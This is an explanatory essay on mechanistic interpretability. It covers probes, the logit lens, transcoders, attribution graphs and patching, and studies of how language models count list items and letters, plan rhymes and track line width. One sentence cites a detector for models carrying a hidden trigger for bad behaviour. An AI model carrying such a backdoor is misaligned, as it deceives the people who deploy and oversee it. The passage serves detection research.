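# How language models represent counts, rhymes and planned words

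## What is inside a language model and how researchers test it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates how it continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model's estimates are good across an enormous body of text. The developers don't program the steps by which the model writes a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps by examining quantities inside the network and relating them to its output.

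Counting and rhyming are convenient abilities to study in this way. A model needs something like a running count of characters to break a line of text at the right width, and it needs the sound that ended the first line to complete a couplet. The text it reads does not state either of these directly, so a model that relies on one must compute it. Researchers can search the network for the result, but it is harder to show that the network uses it.

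### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A surrounding program picks a token, often the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model writes a poem one token at a time.

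At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. This vector is the hidden state. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token alone. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it, so the state works as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

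h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn and MLP are the two parts of a layer, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. The hidden state equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Much of the research relies on this, because researchers can separate a sum into its terms and examine what each one contributed. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into logits.

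Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each position's value the head adds to the current hidden state. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works within a single position. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, usually into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. MLPs compute new information from what the hidden state already contains, and they often supply facts learned in training.

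A toy example shows how attention heads work together. After the sequence A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model made only of attention makes this prediction. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the hidden state at C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, forms a query that matches this information, places its attention weight on C, and raises C's logit.

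### Why next-token training leaves planning open

Training compares the model's probabilities at every position with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The score at each position depends only on the prediction of that next token, not on any later ones. This might suggest that a model has no reason to prepare anything in advance, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that purely word-by-word composition is the natural first guess.

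The inference is wrong, though, because later positions can read earlier hidden states through attention. When the model predicts the twentieth token badly, training also adjusts the components that wrote the hidden state at the tenth. Training can therefore reward storing information at one position for its use at another. In the toy sequence, the trace of B stored at C helps prediction two tokens later. People who write couplets also tend to have an ending in mind, which shapes the middle, so a model that has worked out the likely ending can better predict the middle, one token at a time.

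None of this shows that models do plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) discusses a general argument against it, from Kambhampati and colleagues, that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues answer that such a system could still plan in simple, heuristic ways, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning is also poor. I think these general arguments leave the question undecided.

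### Reading the hidden state: probes and the logit lens

Settling it takes measurements inside the network. A probe is the simplest. Suppose a researcher suspects that the hidden state at some layer contains the length of the current line. They run the model on many texts, store the hidden states, label each with the true length, and fit a small function that predicts the label from the state:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

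Fitting adjusts W and b, and g is the identity when the probe predicts a number or a softmax when it predicts a category. If the probe predicts the length well on texts left out of the fitting, the length is decodable from the hidden state. A failed probe is less conclusive, because the hidden state may contain the information in a form too complex for such a simple function to extract.

A probe's high accuracy also needs checking, because a flexible enough probe can do the computation itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels and compare its accuracy with that on the real labels. Barez and colleagues recommend using this control and the simplest probe that works.

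The logit lens needs no fitting at all. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, as if that layer were the last:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

The result is a ranking of tokens at each layer. On the sequence A B C A B, for instance, C might enter the top twenty halfway through a twelve-layer model and rank first at the end. Middle layers may not store information in the format that the last layer uses, so the ranking may miss or distort it. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Both versions show which tokens researchers can read from a state, but they don't test what those tokens do in the computation.

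### Sparse features and transcoders

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. To list the concepts a model represents without choosing them in advance, researchers could examine its neurons, the individual numbers inside the MLPs, but most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to separate these concepts.

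A transcoder is one such dictionary. It is an auxiliary network that takes in the same hidden state as an MLP and learns to imitate the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write its two steps as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation uses an activation function f to encode the MLP's input h as z, a long list of feature activations. The second decodes z into h̃′, an approximation of the MLP's output. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the amount of activity in z, so nearly all features are zero on any given token. Ideally, each of the few active features responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers use their own judgement to give each feature a rough label, after reading the texts that activate it most and checking which output tokens its column of W_dec makes more or less likely.

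In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the hidden state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is then a sum over the features a of all layers up to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They tested how closely transcoders imitate a model using an 18-layer research model. When features replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which is far from a faithful copy. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. Building such a copy also takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues give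 a figure of about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

### Attribution graphs

Features are a parts list. An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of how the active parts raised or lowered one another on the way to an output token. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with features, add error terms that make up the difference from the original model on that prompt, and hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at the values they had in the original run. With these frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

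A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w_(s→t) is the strength of all the direct routes between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine nodes in ten at the cost of about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

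Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them. A more basic limit is that the graph describes the replacement model. The original model may reach the same output by other means, so the graph remains a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the original.

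### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state and then lets the rest of the computation run. Maar and colleagues compute this vector by taking the mean hidden state over prompts of one kind and subtracting the mean over prompts of another kind. They multiply the vector by a constant (1.5 in their experiments) and add it at one layer and one token. If the output shifts in the intended direction, the hidden state at that spot can influence that property of the output. This doesn't establish that the model uses the same direction without steering, especially when the added vector is much larger than anything the model produces itself.

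In ablation, a researcher sets a feature to zero, or holds it at a negative multiple of its normal value, and checks which behaviours the model loses. Losing a behaviour is evidence that it depends on the feature. If the behaviour remains, that is only weak evidence that the feature isn't involved, because models often have another way to produce the same result.

Activation patching replaces part of the hidden state with its value from a run on a different prompt. If M is some measure of the output, such as the gap in logits between two candidate answers, the effect of a component S on a prompt x is

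s_S(x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

If transplanting an internal state changes the output to match, that state is sufficient to cause the change, at least with the rest of the network in place. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of components proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

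### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce these methods with one short prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The probability that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin" is 98%. The answer would be the same whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, the researchers found features for Dallas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, and Texas. The Texas group contains several features, each of which responds to some Texas-related context. Another group promotes the names of capitals in general, and another promotes "Austin". The researchers had to use some judgement when grouping features. For example, one feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs in the "Austin" group because it promotes the token "Austin".

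The edges form two chains. In one, the Dallas features, and to a lesser extent the state features, activate the Texas features. In the other, the word "capital" activates the features that promote capitals. Together, the chains make "Austin" a more likely output, partly through the "Austin" group and partly by a direct effect on the output. Another edge runs from the Dallas features to the "Austin" group, bypassing the Texas features.

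The researchers tested this on the model itself by inhibiting one group at a time. When they inhibited the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the capital-promoting group, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They had finalized their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects.

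The more telling experiment is a swap. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave a graph of the same shape with California features in the middle. The researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features for one more US state, a Canadian province, a country and an empire:

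| Place named in the other prompt | Features put in for Texas | Strength | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Replacing the Texas features produced the right capital for each replacement, which should not have happened if those features were a by-product. So the model does use the middle step. There is reason for some caution, since replacements other than US states had to be applied much more strongly, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

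A single attribution graph supports only limited conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. In a review on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". The Dallas graph, for example, shows how the model reached Austin on one prompt, but not how models store facts in general. They add that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, so that a quantity that varies smoothly in the hidden state appears as a collection of separate features. This is a concern for anyone using transcoders to study counts.

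### Information that is present and information that is used

If the researchers had used only a probe, and it had identified "Texas" from the hidden state with perfect accuracy, they would have known that the information was present but not whether "Austin" depended on it. A hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later component uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech.

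For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and a simple linear readout separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. A detector needs only a reliable signal, but a claim about how a model does something, such as planning, needs more evidence. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Several earlier studies of later-word prediction relied on decoding alone.

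One can turn a probe into a causal test. In amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction w that the probe reads and removes it from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

If removing the information makes the model worse at a task that should need it, the model was probably using it, unless the removal also damaged something else. Alternatively, researchers can patch only the part of the state that the probe reads, from a prompt with the property into one without it, and check whether the output changes to match. A change in the output is evidence that the model uses the information, but no change may only mean that the model holds the same information elsewhere.

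### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

A model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the next line. The new line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish two ways to do both.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that pointed to the model planning its rhymes, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. A model that improvised would write "His hunger was like a starving" without regard for the rhyme, then choose a last word that fit the sentence and rhymed with "grab it". Inside the model, separate paths for meaning and sound would meet at that last word.

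Planning has two components. In forward planning, the model represents "rabbit" at an earlier point, such as the line break, and this representation causes it to produce "rabbit" seven words later. In backward planning, the model also uses the representation to choose the words in between, so it writes "like a starving" because those words lead up to an animal.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose the words that lead up to it. The planned token must also be more than one step ahead, because otherwise every next-token prediction would count as planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may meet only the first condition, forward planning. It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But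 "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so nothing suggests that the model used its representation of "Austin" to choose "is".

Maar and colleagues define forward planning a little more loosely, as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later word. They apply the causal requirement only to planning they call successful. The property may be a rhyme sound shared by many words, so a model could plan to end on "-ight" without having chosen "light" or "night". They also distinguish implicit planning, which takes place in the hidden states, from explicit planning, which the model writes out. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) distinguishes selecting a target token in advance and writing towards it from improvising one token at a time, much as Hanna and Ameisen do.

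All of these processes can produce the same couplet, so researchers can't tell from the finished text which one took place. They might be able to tell by intervening at the line break, replacing any representation of "rabbit" there with one of a different word. If the model was improvising, the line should stay the same. If it was only planning forward, the last word should change but the words before it should not, even if they no longer suit the ending. If it was also planning backward, the middle of the line should change to fit the new ending. An unchanged line would not rule out planning, because the plan could be held at another token or in a form that the replacement missed.

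## Counting repeated words and letters: a correct count and a wrong answer

A language model may miscount a list because it never computed the right count, or because its hidden states contain the right count but it writes a different number. Several papers from 2026 favour the second explanation, mostly because probes can read the right count from models that answer wrongly.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests a very simple case on five small chat models, two from Meta's Llama-3.2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The prompt lists the word "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears. Each "apple" is a single token, so the models' errors can't come from splitting the word into pieces. The models always output their most likely token, so each gives the same answer every time.

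| Model | Words separated by spaces | Words separated by commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 |

Llama-3.2-1B gives the same answer, 8, at each of six lengths that Venkatesh tried between 8 and 15. It also answers 8 for ten repetitions of "cat", "the" or "X", but it answers correctly for ten different words and for ten repetitions of the digit 1. Separating the repeated items with commas, line breaks or vertical bars corrects the answer in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Llama-3.2-1B. The evidence on Qwen2.5-1.5B conflicts. Commas correct its answer in Venkatesh's main results, but according to an appendix, no separator does.

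### The probe and the logit lens

To look for the count, Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. At every layer, Venkatesh fitted a linear probe to twelve of these states, predicted the count for the thirteenth, and repeated this with each prompt left out in turn. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(n − n̂)² / Σ(n − n̄)²

where n is the true count, n̂ the prediction and n̄ the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0. In Llama-3.2-1B the probe scored above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. On the embeddings it scored −0.17, as it should: the last token is the same in all 13 prompts, so the probe can only guess the average of the other twelve.

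The logit lens shows when the wrong answer appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the ten-apple prompt gives "12" as the top number on entry to layer 14. The top number is still "12" after that layer's attention heads add their output, but it changes to "8" after the MLP adds its own. The number "10" stays among the top five candidates to the end but never overtakes "8". In Llama-3.2-3B, the MLP in layer 22 puts "14" in the lead, layer 24 replaces it with "10", and the MLP in layer 26 restores "14". Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

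### Does the probe read a count?

Thirteen prompts are very few for a probe with a weight for every number in the hidden state. Holding out one prompt at a time is also a mild test, because the probe has usually been trained on the counts on either side. More seriously, the prompts differ only in the number of apples, so each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, and any quantity that grows steadily with length would give a high R². An attention head that spread its attention evenly over the prompt would produce such a quantity in a single layer, since "apple" makes up a larger share of a longer prompt. Probes that predict later words from hidden states raise the same kind of doubt.

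Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They asked seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, for the length of lists of common words, using 40 lists for each length from 3 to 15. When a model got a length wrong, a probe of its hidden states still recovered the true length 85–96% of the time, against about 7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. A probe of the same hidden states for the number that the model wrote was right only 40–76% of the time. These results remove the worry about small samples. But a probe fitted to lengths 3 to 10 was never right on lengths 11 to 15. Its predictions levelled off at about 10, so the model doesn't seem to have a single direction along which counts keep increasing.

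Even in that experiment, the count equals the length of the list. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated the two by mixing the item to be counted with other items. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they could read the count and the total length independently, along nearly perpendicular directions. So larger models represent the count itself, but nobody has shown this for the small models in Venkatesh's study.

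### Does the model use it?

The claim that layer 14 overwrites a correct count fits poorly with one of Venkatesh's own measurements. The top number on entry to that layer is "12" at every length tested from 7 to 15, so the MLP replaces one wrong number with another. The correct count might be present in a form the logit lens misses. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found the lens too noisy to rely on for numbers, which would also make it weak evidence about which component wrote the wrong answer.

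Ablation is the better test. Venkatesh set the output of the layer-14 MLP to zero and let the model answer:

| Number of apples | Normal answer | Answer without the layer-14 MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

Removing this MLP changes the output but never corrects a wrong answer, and with eight apples it makes the model's only right answer wrong. If the MLP were suppressing a correct count, removing it should have produced the right answer at least sometimes.

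Results from Llama-3.2-3B give the argument more support. Venkatesh replaced the output of its layer-26 MLP with that MLP's average output on lists of different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three of these are right and the others are off by one. The replacement may itself push the answer towards 11, because this model answers 11 when given ten different words. Still, the answers now rise with the length of the list, which suggests that some information about the count affects the answer once the MLP's usual output is gone.

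Ait Hou and colleagues tried a similar repair on a larger scale. Qwen2.5-32B always counts their lists of ten common words correctly, but it gets only 5% of the eleven-word lists right and tends to answer 12 for them. Multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20–25% of errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which also tends to answer with even numbers. When they applied the change to all the lists in Qwen, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The change seems to have weakened a bias toward even numbers, which had been helping on even-length lists, rather than removed an obstacle to counting correctly.

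Dai and Fan moved the hidden state at the prompt's last token, where Venkatesh had placed the probe, along the direction from which their own probe read the count. The answer stayed the same at nearly every layer they tried, in all six models. When they replaced the entire final-layer state at that token with one from another prompt, the answer changed to match that prompt's. The state there therefore determines the answer, but the model doesn't take the answer from the direction the probe reads. Dai and Fan tested different models from Venkatesh's, so their result doesn't refute the earlier claim, but it shows that a high R² at the last token is weak evidence that a model uses the count the probe reads.

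### Counting letters in a word

Results for letter counting are similar, but some information is lost earlier. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

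Their probes had far more data, typically 1,000 words for each count, and they tested each probe only on words outside its training set. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers. Some of that accuracy may come from word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% in every layer. So part of the information doesn't reach that token, and activation patching found no attention head that specialises in carrying it there.

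The authors attribute the rest of the failure to suppression in the last two layers. At each layer they used the logit lens to compute

Δp = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

and found that it rose most near the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and the final MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. However, Δp also rises when a layer promotes the wrong answer without lowering the right one. Datta and colleagues also averaged it only over prompts that the model got wrong, where the gap has to be positive by the end. The stronger evidence is from patching: when they copied one final-layer head's output from a prompt with the desired answer into another prompt, the model moved further from that answer. They did not remove the late components to see whether the right count would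 come out.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a rival explanation that does not require any component to overwrite anything. In Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models, probes recover counts with R² above 0.99, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the rows of the unembedding matrix that score the digits. The cosine between them is at most 0.032, about what two random directions would give, so a count stored along that direction would barely affect the digits' logits. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) also locates the failure of single-digit counting at this final read-out.

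Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among those digits, accuracy rose from 10–24% to between 61% and 100%, depending on the task, but it was 0% when the model could write anything. Retraining some of the attention weights instead gave 83% accuracy without that restriction. The read-out therefore can't be the only problem, and what reaches the last position also has to change. However, retraining can teach a model a new way to count, so a successful repair is only indirect evidence about what was wrong before.

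### How a count builds up along a list

Probes at the end of the prompt miss most of the counting process. Hasani and colleagues followed the count from item to item in Qwen2.5-7B with a tool called CountScope. The tool copies the hidden states of one list item into a placeholder in an otherwise empty counting prompt, which the model then answers. If the model answers "4", the copied states encoded a count of four in a form the model can use.

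In lists of identical items, each item carried its own position. The model gave the matching number with a probability of 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. So the model keeps a running count, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with characters when it breaks lines. To find out how the count goes up, the researchers copied the states of the last k items of one list over those of the first k items of another. If the first list has five items, the second has four, and k is 2, the second list will start with states that carry "4" and "5". If each item adds one to the count before it, the next two items will carry "6" and "7", and the model will answer 7. If the model works out the total afresh, it will answer 4.

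They scored this prediction with a measure of causal influence:

CI = ½ [ (P(r̃ | C\*) − P(r̃ | C′)) + (P(r′ | C′) − P(r′ | C\*)) ]

Here C′ is the second list before patching, C\* is the same list afterwards, r′ is the original answer and r̃ is the predicted new one. A score of 1 would mean that patching moved all the probability from the old answer to the predicted one. With k = 2 the score was 0.90 when the question came before the list, but only 0.16 when it came after. So the model counts by adding to the latest value, at least when the question comes first.

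The model seems to take its answer from the largest count in the list rather than the last one. Replacing the final item of a five-item list with the final item of an eight-item list made the model tend to answer 8. Replacing the final item of a seven-item list with the final item of a three-item list pushed the answer towards 6, the largest count left.

The hidden states of commas also encode the count, often more clearly than those of the items. When the researchers replaced every comma's hidden state with that of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical items and by 0.97 for mixed ones. This may partly explain why commas help Llama-3.2-3B in Venkatesh's test. Larger counts also took more layers to form. The numbers 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. The researchers suggest that a model's depth limits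 how far it can count, though they measured this only up to nine.

### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan measured this limit in 205 models, with tools switched off. They gave each model sequences of one repeated character, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and defined its counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items. The best model reached 627, and every model with a clear result failed well before the test's ceiling of 3,000. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reached 317, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. As sequences get longer, accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. Capacity also depends on the format. One leading model counts to 89 when the items are separated by commas but only to 19 with section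 signs (§).

They also intervened on the six open-weight models they had probed for count and length. Increasing the internal count at every item position, from the middle layers onwards, shifted the answer in three models by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit added and had no effect on the other three. They then replaced the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a different list. The model continued from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases in gpt-oss-20b and 9 of 20 in Gemma 4 26B. These results agree with Hasani's experiments and locate the usable count at the item positions, in the middle of the network.

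Past a model's capacity, shifting the count at the items has little effect, at most 0.1 per unit. In the early layers, the probe's reading still rises with the true count, but in five of the models it rises only a third to a half as fast as below capacity. In the last layer, it falls as the count rises. None of the positions that Dai and Fan examined still gave the exact number. For long lists, then, the representation itself has become too coarse, so the problem is not only in the output.

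### Splitting the list and counting in writing

If a model counts short lists reliably, one remedy is to give it several short lists. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided lists of identical items with vertical bars and told the model to write down the count for each part before the total. They compared this with doing only one of the two things, or neither:

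| Model and number of items | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, written steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

The authors conclude that a model needs both the bars and the written part-counts. That holds for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with bars alone, perhaps because it can write the part-counts in its reasoning before it answers.

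CountScope shows that the bars help Qwen2.5-7B because the running count restarts after each one and so stays small. The last item and comma of a part carry that part's count, and attention heads in the later layers, above all one in layer 22, move it to the position where the model writes it. A different head in the same layer matters most for the total. In one example, one list had parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, and another had parts of 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the hidden states behind the middle counts changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, as if the model had added the swapped numbers. Without written steps, the model has no separate part-counts to add and may give the largest available count instead. In that condition, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers on lists of 11 to 30 items equalled the size of the largest part.

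Written reasoning also helps when the items are scattered through a long text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had models count short records about cities hidden in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning before the answer raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in each of 12 comparisons. Certain attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once when the model answers directly, whereas a model that reasons first lists the records one by one, and heads concentrate on each record just before the model writes it down. A simple classifier could also identify the current count from 98% of the hidden states in Qwen3-8B's written list, compared with 46% of those at the records in the passage.

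The models use these states. When the researchers copied the state from a later entry of an unnumbered list into an earlier one, Qwen3-8B skipped ahead to the matching record in 24 of 30 trials. When it gives the total, the model relies only on the list it has written. Blanking the hidden states of the original records left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 97%, while blanking those of the written list cut it to 1%. Listing can still produce errors because any lookup can fail. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, a list of N records is correct with probability (1 − γ)^N, so a 1% failure rate gives about 82% accuracy on 20 records.

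Written reasoning mostly stops helping when models count long runs of identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Individual models gained or lost a great deal. They argue that a written note is useful only if the model can tie it to a place in the text. City records have names, so a model can identify the last one it listed and move on to the next. One "a" in a row of three hundred looks like any other, unless something such as a vertical bar marks the place. Ait Hou and colleagues used lists of different words, and making the model list the items before answering brought accuracy to 97% or more in all three models tested.

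## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Training text rarely requires a model to count repeated words, but it often contains lines of a fixed width. Old emails, source code and court rulings tend to break a line wherever the next word would cross a set limit, and predicting those breaks improves a model's training score. Even small models learn to do this. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas example.

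### The aluminum prompt

Their main example is a short passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", uses 42 characters and leaves eight. The obvious next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. The model should therefore predict a line break, and it does so with a probability of 0.79. In the 2026 archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues pair this prompt with one about atomic number 50. The next word in that prompt is "tin", which fits on the same line because it would bring the line to only 46 characters.

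The prompt doesn't include the line width or the lengths of the tokens. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. Whether to break the line then depends on the number of characters used so far, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word.

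An attribution graph of this prompt contains features for all four. Features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into features for the current count and the line width. The count and width features activate features for the distance to the end of the line, which combine with features for "aluminum" to make a line break more likely.

To measure these quantities over many texts, the researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, the model gave the correct breaks a high probability by the third line.

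### Ten features and one curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. A linear probe can read this count from the hidden state after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) with an R² of 0.985. Probes for the number of apples in a list scored just as well, but their scores were little evidence of how the model stored or used that count. The high score here also doesn't mean that the character count lies along a single direction.

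Gurnee and colleagues used a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten features whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the count grew. Two of them were active on "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to about 45 to 65. The ranges are wider at higher counts, so the features separate 5 from 10 more sharply than 105 from 110. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

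For most counts, two features are active, and one weakens as the next strengthens, as expected if the features approximate a curve. The researchers averaged the layer-2 hidden states at each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the 150 averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. The curve bends through all six dimensions, but it is a feature manifold with one intrinsic dimension because a single number fixes a point on it. Hidden states rebuilt from the ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

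A linear probe can score well on a helix and still be misleading about its shape, because a helix moves steadily along its axis as it turns. The probe can capture the position along the axis and miss the turns.

The researchers also trained a classifier with one output for each count from 1 to 150. After layer 1, its root mean squared error was 5 characters. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 corresponds to a similar error, 5.3 characters, if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. These errors are large for the aluminum prompt, where the word is only two characters too long, but the representation becomes sharper over the next few layers.

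### Why the curve ripples

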